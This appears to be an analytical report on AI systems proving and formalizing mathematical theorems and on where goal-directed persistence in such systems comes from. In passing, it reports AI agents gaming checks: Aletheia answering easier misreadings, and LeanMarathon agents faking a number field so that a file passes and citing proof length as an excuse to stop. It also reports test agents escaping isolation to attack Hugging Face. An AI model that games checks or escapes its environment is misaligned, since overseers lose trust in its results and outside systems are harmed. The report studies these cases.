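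He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, he was told the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Scientific American reports that the model's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's.

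The dispute matters a lot for credit but less for the question of planning. The official problem includes versions with a force, and OpenAI assigned those versions to some of the groups. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. People had devised the strategy, whether the agents took it from those papers or learned it from Buckmaster's drafts. The agents added the step that made the force smooth. If they picked the strategy out of the literature themselves, they also showed some judgement about which approach was promising.

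### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI used far less human direction for its October release, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. By comparison, 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would add up to a century of work, although OpenAI's agents did not all start at once.

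The model had about 4,000 problems to try and lost only some computing time on each failure, whereas a mathematician who chose ten hopeless problems in a row might lose a decade. OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders can't rerun the prompts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers objected to this.

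### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes Alpöge's method as "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a result from OpenAI's October release, in which Alpöge recognised an argument related to one by Sergei Stepanov.

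Stepanov's argument proves a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a zero 20 times over, there can be at most 50 solutions. Mathematicians detect these repeats by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

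Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two very different ideas from a simplified setting, and wrote, "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting." This led the two of them to consider chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would take the place of one repeat. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*, or 1,000 lifts for a sum of length a million. After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

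Alpöge admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages, and he released the proof before he fully understood it. He also suspects he built some strange and inefficient choices into the argument. His account is a recollection, based partly on a timeline Claude put together, and we can't tell from it what Claude would have done without him. In August, when Anthropic simply asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the model failed but produced a smaller new result. The two attempts can't be compared fairly, because OpenAI's October result did not exist in August and the models may have differed.

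The proof filled 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines in total. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length.

| | Unit distance | Navier–Stokes | 722 manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | OpenAI staff, as part of a collection | OpenAI staff, after hearing rumours | OpenAI staff, who chose about 4,000 | Alpöge |
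| Who chose the approach? | The model | The agents, using a strategy close to one that people had published | Mostly the model | Alpöge set the direction, and Claude worked out much of the route |
| How long did it take? | Not reported | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | The equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result | About six weeks |
| How many agents? | One model, in one shot | About 10,000 | Usually one | Not reported |
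| What did people do on the way? | Nothing until the proof existed | Moved agents, supplied the Euler solution, installed a newer model and shared insights between groups | Usually nothing | Steered the work towards a promising analogy |

### One prompt or six weeks of guidance

If a model succeeds after a single prompt, nobody corrected it along the way, so the model did any planning the solution needed after the prompt. The solution may not have needed much planning. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to ten yes-or-no choices, a solver without them has only 1,024 combinations to try, but thirty choices give more than a billion.

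Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short series of suggestions, including "look for a counterexample" and trying number fields of increasing degree. A model that keeps searching could find such a proof by trying many combinations, even if it could barely predict where each would lead. Shankar's description of quick changes between ideas fits this explanation. But Gowers saw no obvious sign in the model's reasoning that it searches less efficiently than people do, and the methodical work after the crucial idea looks more like planning. Published reasoning can help distinguish this kind of search from planning, but OpenAI released only an abridged version for the unit distance problem.

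Long human guidance makes the result harder to interpret. For six weeks Alpöge and Claude met obstacles and kept returning to one target, so together they behaved much as Soares says a system must to succeed at a long task. But the lasting aim belonged at least partly to Alpöge, who had hoped to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. His guidance may have been indispensable, or it may only have saved Claude some time. The proof is the most impressive of the four results, but it is weak evidence about whether such work requires a machine with a lasting aim of its own. Yudkowsky, who had accepted in 2021 that an AI might prove the hypothesis before the end of the world, now calls the proof a warning sign.

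Navier–Stokes falls between these cases, because the agents worked for days towards one result but staff kept deciding where to direct the effort. All four cases are successes that companies chose to announce. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof that was wrong. The September effort began with every open Millennium problem, and OpenAI reported solving only one, although staff had moved agents away from the others.

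### New theory or known tools?

The unit distance proof uses mostly known tools. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work on number fields, and the new step was to let the degree of the fields grow without limit. Wood believes that she and the other experts would have found the counterexample if someone had gathered them and persuaded them to look for one. Shankar nevertheless credits the model with an original and ingenious idea. Thomas Bloom thinks the proof reveals a deeper connection between geometry and number theory than anyone had suspected, though he finds no powerful new geometric tools in it. Mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

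Gowers was relieved that the AI had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas he thought a proof would need a major new idea. The Navier–Stokes result is also a construction, since it needs only one example of a flow that blows up. This explanation is harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because its proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

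Whether the Riemann proof contains new theory is still unclear. It builds on Stepanov's argument and uses theta lifts, which were already known, but chaining them to replace repeated zeros appears to be new. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks the 17 million lines almost certainly contain some new connection or technique, though no human has read them. Pagel calls the task of finding these ideas the "extraction problem". The 722 manuscripts pose the same problem, and the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the manuscripts' release as "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

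### Is an unreadable proof mathematics?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof nobody can understand has not yet served its purpose. They think proofs should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can see for themselves why a theorem is true, and shareable, so that people can discuss the ideas and build on them. A machine can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it. Mathematicians have long regarded formal proofs as an ideal, but De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should reconsider what they want from a proof now that AI is writing so many formal ones.

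One reply separates knowing that a theorem is true from understanding why. The Lean proof provides the knowledge, and accepting it takes less trust than the argument suggests. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows the Lean statements of the five theorems and explains why they express the hypothesis and its generalisation. A person has to understand those statements but not the 17 million lines. Rubinstein also published the scripts for checking the proof, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. Six separately built checking programs have accepted the short version.

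An unreadable proof may also become readable later. The unit distance argument now fits on a few pages, and Rubinstein began writing a guide to the Riemann proof within days. The guide is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses, so De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians do not yet understand the theorem. But "empty triumph" is too strong, because many earlier results depended on the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that condition.

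Their argument also doesn't weaken the evidence for what the machine can do, since finding a correct proof is just as hard whether or not people can read it. But how much planning went into a proof is hard to judge when nobody can follow it. Sernau's version shows that most of the original length was unnecessary. Claude may have tried far more than it needed and left much of it in the proof, or it may have followed a clear plan and written it out at enormous length. A reader couldn't tell which without knowing why each lemma is there.

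## Where is the goal in a system built around a language model?

Even when nobody guides an AI system through a proof, something has to keep it working after a failed attempt. That may be the language model itself or ordinary software around it. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected an AI mathematician to need an "outer framework" to direct its search, and several of the systems that now prove theorems have one. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, has a scaffold simple enough to examine part by part.

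### Generate, verify, revise, stop

Aletheia has three parts, a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, and each works by calling a Gemini language model. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, show in a flowchart how the parts fit together:

1. A person enters a problem, and the Generator writes a candidate solution in ordinary mathematical prose.
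2. The Verifier reads the solution and judges whether it is correct, needs minor fixes or is critically flawed.
3. A correct solution becomes the final output. If the solution needs minor fixes, the Reviser edits it and the Verifier reads it again. If it is critically flawed, the Generator starts over.
4. The loop stops when the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Aletheia can then report "No solution found".

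The Verifier can catch the Generator's errors even though both use the same kind of model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can recognise flaws it overlooked while writing a proof if it checks the finished answer separately from the reasoning that produced it. The paper suggests that the model may overlook these flaws at first because training encourages it to guess or bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

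A loop like this can keep attempting a problem even if the model alone would not. Suppose the Generator has a 10% chance of writing a correct proof each time, and the Verifier accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. With up to 20 fresh attempts, the loop returns a correct proof about 66% of the time, a wrong one about 30% of the time and nothing about 4% of the time, though the model is no better at mathematics than before. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model that lacks the key idea may fail every time. The wrong proofs also show that the loop aims at the Verifier's approval, which is only a proxy for correctness.

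Both effects appeared in the first round of First Proof, where Feng, Jung and colleagues ran Aletheia on two versions of Gemini (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as any problem before it, partly because the drafts needed more rounds to satisfy the Verifier. One version solved it. A further automatic check judged the other version's proof fixable, and the system revised it without human help. Experts then found a critical flaw in the revised proof, because both of its arguments relied on a claim that needs an extra assumption.

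Aletheia also gives up often, which its designers consider an advantage because experts have little time to check proofs. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of its answers were correct. Both versions returned nothing for four of the ten First Proof problems.

### The same loop by hand

Liam Price, who worked on Erdős problems with Kevin Barreto, ran a similar loop by copying and pasting. According to Quanta Magazine, he asked a chatbot for a solution, then gave the answer to a fresh chat to check. He repeated this until he had something that looked workable. Barreto then helped him find mathematicians to check it, because Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check it himself.

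Price therefore kept the attempt going and decided when to stop, but contributed little of the mathematics. A short program can do the same job, which is roughly what a company's scaffold does.

The fresh chat serves the same purpose as Aletheia's separate Verifier. *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source proof-writing system, warns that a prover and a verifier that share a context can end up reasoning in circles, so the system separates them. In one experiment, its verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. With a sample this small, a verifier whose approvals were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching that record.

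Such loops can greatly improve a model's results. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a pipeline of checking and refinement that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The pipeline worked with models from three companies, all of which did much worse without it.

### Five places to look

Goal-directed behaviour in a system like Aletheia or Price's could come from any of five places, and different evidence would point to each.

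| Place | What it could contribute | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The person's choice of problem | Aiming the system at something it can solve | Success drops sharply on problems that nobody selected for it |
| The prompt | The target, and how hard to try | A few changed words alter what the system pursues or when it stops |
| The loop that retries | Starting again after a failure | The same model stops early without the loop and succeeds with it |
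| The model's own reasoning | Choosing steps for what they will make possible | Given one prompt and no loop, the model drops failed approaches and returns to the target |
| Training that rewarded correct answers | A lasting tendency to seek whatever earned reward | The tendency appears under many prompts and loops, even when they discourage it |

The choice of problem mattered for Aletheia's most independent research result. Tony Feng and two colleagues had added a question from their own research to an internal benchmark, asking for some of the constants called eigenweights, which arise in arithmetic geometry. Models came closer to the answer as they got more computing time, and eventually one found it. That success encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem, which the mathematicians had not solved. Aletheia solved it without human help, using techniques from a different field,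 but people had noticed that the problem was within reach. On most of the benchmark's research problems, AI made no progress by itself, and Feng and colleagues say that finding successful cases may take a good intuition for what the AI can do.

To see how much the loop contributed, the team also tested Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel, without Aletheia's scaffold. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice as much computation per problem. It also gave satisfactory answers for 3 of the 5 research papers to which Aletheia had contributed. Most of these results therefore did not depend on Aletheia's loop, and any planning they required took place inside Deep Think. The comparison probably overstates the loop's value, because the team tested Deep Think only where Aletheia had already succeeded.

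When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that it is not the intended one. Nobody requested this behavior, and its most likely source is training. Feng and colleagues compare it to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose. If training rewards any answer that passes a check, answering an easy interpretation can be rewarded as much as answering the intended one. Another possible explanation is that the model cannot tell which interpretation Erdős intended. One could test this by asking it separately which one he meant. If it identified the right interpretation and still answered the easier question, that explanation would be ruled out.

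### Told that a problem is open

In December 2025, Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it in the prompt that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is." They did not publish a controlled comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Their observation doesn't show that GPT-5.2 lacked a goal. A planner weighs the value of success by its probability. Suppose a proof is worth 100 times as much to the planner as an hour of its time. Working another hour then makes sense only if the chance of success in that hour is above 1%. A solver told that a problem is open might estimate 0.1% and stop, while one told that it is easy might estimate 20% and continue, even though both value the proof equally.

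The low estimate is also not unreasonable in general, since Aletheia found apparently new solutions to only 4 of 700 open Erdős problems, but it was wrong about the few problems that GPT-5.2 could solve. Even an attempt that will probably fail may be worth making if computing is cheap, and a model that cared about the proof as much as Price did might have tried.

The effect may also come from imitating training text, with no goal or estimate involved. In that text, an exercise usually comes with a solution, while a discussion of an open problem may end with a survey of partial results. A model that imitates both would behave much as Barreto describes.

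Goedecke's *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that kept trying to give up while searching for a new attack on AES, a widely used encryption method. The prompting seems to have consisted of asking for a breakthrough and telling the model every few hours to keep looking. These reminders contained no new information about how hard the problem was. The person giving them seems to have supplied persistence that the model lacked, although the reminders may also have implied that success was possible.

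OpenAI used similar encouragement on a famous mathematics problem. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after being told not to give up. The conjecture says that any network that can't be split by cutting a single link has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice, as the outlines of a cube's six faces do. Nobody can tell how much the encouragement helped without a record of attempts that lacked it.

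The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture doesn't help answer this question. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures, roughly, how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1, and the map to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it.

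In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. A person therefore supplied the target, but the credit doesn't show whether the model needed encouragement to finish. Goedecke describes Mythos, not Fable, as trying to give up, and that was during the search for an attack on AES.

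Some models do write out a mistaken estimate. Goedecke quotes DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Ten disks take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, and the model wrote that producing them all by hand was impossible, though a language model can easily write out a thousand moves. Goedecke also used a small Qwen model after a software tool had removed its tendency to refuse. It readily attempted the puzzle with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, but failed about halfway. A model's tendency to attempt a task and its ability to complete it can therefore change separately, so a model that gives up may or may not have been able to finish.

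Encouragement may also improve a model's output as well as keep it from stopping. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the AlphaEvolve experiments, said the system did better when its prompts included positive reinforcement. AlphaEvolve's loop keeps prompting the model for new programs whatever it does, so the improvement probably came from better or bolder edits.

### A goal in the whole but not in the model

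If a person's reminders can make a model persist, a timer that sends the same reminder every few hours might too. Together, the timer and the model may keep returning to a target despite obstacles. This is wanting in the behaviorist sense, which does not require either part to have a goal. The timer has no goal, and the model may not have one either.

A participant in the debate over Soares's argument doubted its alarming conclusion but made this case for it. Someone who examined only the language model's inputs and outputs might find no worrying aim, but the model and a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next step could together form a system that does pursue one. Builders working on harder problems also face pressure to let the system remove obstacles by itself, because waiting for people is slow. After enough steps in this direction, the whole system could be dangerous even though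 nobody trained a network to have goals about the outside world.

The main reply is that people can read and change this kind of goal, as they can with AlphaEvolve's scorer. Feng and colleagues published the prompt for the extra check on Aletheia's First Proof answers. It tells a model to act as an expert reviewer, check the proof line by line, and declare it correct, wrong or fixable. A person who wants a stricter standard can edit a sentence, and one who wants less persistence can lower the limit on attempts. Nothing in Aletheia's published design would resist either change, so this goal is not the kind of want that worried Paul Christiano.

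The reply is convincing about the stopping rule but less so about the target. Aletheia had no published instruction to choose the easiest interpretation of an Erdős problem, yet most of its technically correct answers did not address the intended question. Mathematicians discovered this by reading the answers. They could not have predicted it from the prompt, because the whole system's target also depends on what its model learned in training and what its Verifier accepts.

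### When the model runs the loop

In some newer systems, agents do the jobs that people did for Aletheia. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a mode that starts from a research goal in plain text. An agent called the scout searches lists of open problems, chooses one, and writes the task and the program that scores the answers. It must also supply at least four test cases with known results. A fixed program runs the scorer on those cases, and another agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the scorer would accept.

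In this system, agents choose the problem and run much of the loop, but people can still read the target because the scout has to write it as a program. Attacking the scorer is also a way to look for gaps between the stated goal and the one the system would actually pursue. However, the default goal is limited to problems much like AlphaEvolve's, in which the best known result is a number or object that a program can check exactly.

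Other systems store more of what guides their work outside the model. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), a system called Danus coordinates parallel workers through a shared network of facts that a separate verifier has reviewed. Another, Ansatz, also records plans and counterexamples and can reuse its experience on later problems. A plan can then last for a whole project even if each call to the model starts afresh. Deleting the record is a way to test where the plan comes from. If the system returns to the same plan, it probably came from the model's reasoning or training.

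In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude managed much more of the process. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left all the mathematical choices to it. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. It proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

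No fixed scaffold chose among those ideas, so this is better evidence of planning by the model than Aletheia's retries are. The run also fits the argument about wholes, because each subagent could work on a narrow question while the group advanced a larger project. But the group finished with a different theorem from the one the employee had named. The agents may have sensibly settled for the nearest result they could reach, or their goal may have drifted. Readers cannot tell which from the prompt alone, and reading everything the agents wrote is hardly practical. They produced about 31 million tokens, or some 23 million words, which would take a person nearly nine months of full-time reading at 250 words a minute.

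Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into the same difficulty in their own experiment. They gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make "real, correct, useful progress" and not to stop. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the researchers estimate would take months to review. The instruction was short and easy to change, but the researchers could not tell from it what the agents would work on next.

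Telling an agent not to stop doesn't guarantee that it will return to its target either. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with agents that run their own loop for hours or days, warns that these agents may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the research plan lacks detail. Such an agent keeps using a method that no longer serves the goal, whereas Soares's argument requires an agent that keeps the goal and changes its method as often as necessary.

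The clearest case against relying on a readable assignment comes from outside mathematics. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents exploited a service they could reach from their isolated environments, used it to get onto the internet, and turned it into a message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 helped to attack the working systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". People had written the agents' assignments and could have read them at any time, but this did not prevent the attack. The assignments were hacking tasks, so a group of theorem provers would have had less reason to do the same.

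## Do proof projects that run for weeks show lasting pursuit of a goal?

Most of the AI systems described so far worked for hours or days. A mathematician steered the longest effort, the six-week proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Formalization projects, in which the system rewrites an existing human proof in Lean, have also run for weeks, some with much less guidance.

Proof projects that run for weeks are a good test of persistence. The target is fixed, so it is easy to see whether the system has kept to it. Thousands of lemmas depend on one another, and a wrong statement can waste all the work that relies on it. Lean also flags every missing step, whereas a prose proof can skip one with the word "clearly". The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in August 2026 uses 29,511 theorems. If 99.9% of them had been right, about thirty would still have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues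 regard sustained coordination between models, tools and people as part of the mathematical task at this scale.

Formalization is easier than research in that the system never has to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing, since it starts with the information that the theorem is true and that a route to it exists. GPT-5.2 was in a similar position when Barreto and Price told it that an open problem was easy.

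Soares's criterion is that a system keeps returning to one target despite obstacles. To apply it to a project, we need to know which obstacles arose, who noticed them and who changed the plan.

### Gauss and its human planners

In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size and bounds the error. The company says the formalization has about 25,000 lines of code and 1,100 theorems and definitions.

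Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, explained how the company divided the work. People wrote a blueprint listing the intermediate statements in ordinary mathematical language, and Gauss translated the statements into Lean and proved them. When Gauss failed, it produced an analysis of why. The step might be too big, the Lean translation faulty, or the original statement false. A mathematician then revised the blueprint, often by adding intermediate statements. One difficult step ended up with its own network of lemmas.

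Faulty translations were a particular problem because Gauss sometimes skipped them and sometimes built on them. Jason Rute, another participant in the discussion, gave a toy example. Someone who needs the fact that 1/2 is less than 1 might write it in Lean without specifying the kind of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers, for which 1/2 rounds down to 0. The statement is true and easy to prove, but useless for an argument about fractions.

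Gauss identified many of the obstacles, but people changed the plan. The project lasted about three weeks, according to Rute, and the sustained pursuit of its goal over that time came largely from people.

Gauss needed less help with sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions in 2016, and in 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the solution. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss finished the project in five days, expanding it from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. The human team had expected to need another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Gauss again followed a human blueprint, but neither account mentions anyone revising it during those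 five days.

Gauss then took two weeks to formalize the solution in 24 dimensions. Poiroux told Scientific American that this time Gauss had received only the published paper. It must have made its own blueprint or worked without one. Math, Inc. does not describe what went wrong, so the result shows that Gauss could reach a distant goal but not how it recovered from setbacks.

In eight dimensions, Gauss also reached a narrower goal than people had in mind. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the project's members wanted to understand it better and build a library that others could use. Gauss often repeated the same pattern instead of turning it into a reusable lemma, and it proved separately that 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues say that generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. A system can therefore persist towards a goal that Lean can check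 without pursuing the goal that people care about.

### How LeanMarathon stays on course

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a system in which agents also revise the blueprint. It starts from a research paper and a list of the theorems to formalize, and it divides the work among four kinds of agent:

1. The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes a Lean file with all the statements but none of the proofs.
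2. The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems in the file with the intended ones. It cannot edit the file, and nobody starts proving anything until it finds no mismatch.
3. An ordinary program finds every unproved lemma whose prerequisites already have proofs, and gives each one to a separate Worker. The Worker first looks for mistakes in the statement and tries to refute it, then tries to prove it. It cannot change the statement.
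4. If a Worker finds a defect, the Refiner compares that part of the file with the paper and repairs it.
5. An automatic check accepts or rejects every change. It rejects any lemma that no later result uses, because a system that has wandered off tends to leave such lemmas behind.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until every statement has a proof.

The agents' only shared memory is this file and a public log of changes and defects, so the project isn't harmed if an agent keeps no memory after finishing a task.

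In three runs, LeanMarathon formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. This required proving 258 lemmas and theorems. Each run cost between $189 and $624. Even with agents working in parallel, the longest run needed about 41 hours of agent time from start to finish.

Most obstacles came from the Lean file rather than the papers. In the longest run, the Refiner dealt with 32 defective areas. The file had departed from the paper in 26 of them, and the paper had left something out in the other six. One defect arose because Lean defines the sum of a divergent series as 0, so a theorem meant to bound a sum was true even when the series diverged. The Refiner had to return to one especially hard lemma in ten rounds.

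In another run, a Worker found a real gap in a published proof. The proof used a bound on every term in a stretch of a sequence, but the bound could fail at the first term. The Refiner changed an earlier lemma to allow for this and recovered the conclusion. The agents in this run both noticed the obstacle and changed the plan.

A single agent, Harmonic's Aristotle, did much worse with the same two papers. It worked on one for more than 40 hours and left the two deepest results unproved. It stopped work on the other after more than 24 hours, leaving a 24-line file whose only theorem had no proof. Its report cited Math, Inc.'s earlier formalization of this theorem as a sign that such tasks typically need a dedicated team.

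### Twelve days in the wrong direction

An earlier version of LeanMarathon shows what drift looks like over a long run. Zhang and colleagues tried it on one of the two papers and later ran the current version on the same paper. The first two rows of the table describe the two differences between the versions.

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Refiner read the paper? | No | Yes |
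| When could a Worker give up on a lemma? | When it estimated that the proof would exceed a fixed number of lines | Only when it found a specific defect |
| Length of the run | About 12 days | About 3 days |
| Defects reported | 137 | 16 |
| Final Lean file | 12,910 lines, 26 missing proofs | 8,513 lines, no missing proofs |
| Target theorems proved | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Without the paper, the Refiner could not tell whether a lemma was failing because of a bad translation or a gap in the original argument. It invented new machinery, which later repairs expanded. The Workers came to use the line limit as an excuse, and fourteen of their reports cited the length of a proof instead of a mistake. People who had the paper eventually intervened twice and identified what had gone wrong, but the project had drifted too far to save, so they started again.

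The agents in the earlier version never stopped working, so they were persistent in one sense. But the file they worked from had come to describe a different argument, and each agent responded sensibly to what the file said. Agents can drift this way without any change in their goals, simply because they lack the information that would show them they are off course.

The comparison has only one run of each version on this paper, and both changes happened together. It can't show how much each change contributed, or how often a team without the paper would drift. Zhang and colleagues regard both changes as necessary.

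LeanMarathon also failed to formalize OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. The proof relies on number theory that is mostly missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the rules forbade assuming the missing results. The agents instead defined a fake number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file passed every automatic check, but later steps needed a genuine number field, and the run got stuck on the same lemma round after round. The agents kept working towards a file that passed the checks after they had lost any chance of proving the theorem.

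### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest of these projects is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents worked on it for eleven days in August. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains.

People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though they also encouraged the agents and occasionally set priorities with comments such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Such comments are a form of planning, but they were a very small part of what 29,511 theorems required.

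In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The eventual run used Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group whose leader, Tianyi Peng, also works at Anthropic. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me*, nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform. An agent can prove a theorem by relying on lemmas that nobody has proved yet, and each of these lemmas becomes an open task for any agent. Once they are all proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved too. The plan is thus a tree with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top, and an agent looking for work can pick any unproved statement at the end of a branch.

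Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with extracts from the agents' reasoning. They met several kinds of obstacle:

- On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's proof relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its route, noting that the statement might still be true.
- On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma with an estimate of a few days depended on a theorem that the project had rated at months. It found a shortcut for the case that Fermat's Last Theorem needs.
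- On the ninth day, an agent thought of a more elegant way to prove a lemma by counting zeros on a circle. The count would have needed tools that nobody had built yet, so the agent returned to its original plan.
- On the last day, an agent learned of an objection to a lemma that it had approved. It found its own mistake and decided to post a correction.

The third case is consequentialist planning on a small scale, because the agent compared two routes by predicting how much work each would take. Such predictions were often poor. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished it that evening. A step estimated at "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes.

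The agents stayed close to the target. They proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses all but about 800 (less than 3%) of them. On the seventh day, the number of proved theorems in the tree under Fermat's Last Theorem fell because a change of plan altered which statements the proof depended on. A system that only tried to increase that number would have avoided the change.

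Claude chose most of these extracts, and Anthropic has not independently checked their mathematical claims. They show that agents could notice mistakes and change course, but not how often they failed to.

The table applies Soares's criterion to all the projects.

| Project | Time | Main obstacles | Who noticed them? | Who changed the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | About 3 weeks | Steps that were too big, faulty statements | Gauss and people | People |
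| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | 5 days for Gauss | Missing proofs in a human blueprint | People, beforehand | No reported changes |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | 2 weeks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| LeanMarathon | Up to 41 hours of agent time from start to finish | Statements that had drifted, gaps in the papers | Mostly Workers | The Refiner |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | False lemmas, failed routes, poor estimates | Mostly other agents | The agents, with some priorities from people |

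### Persistence in the files

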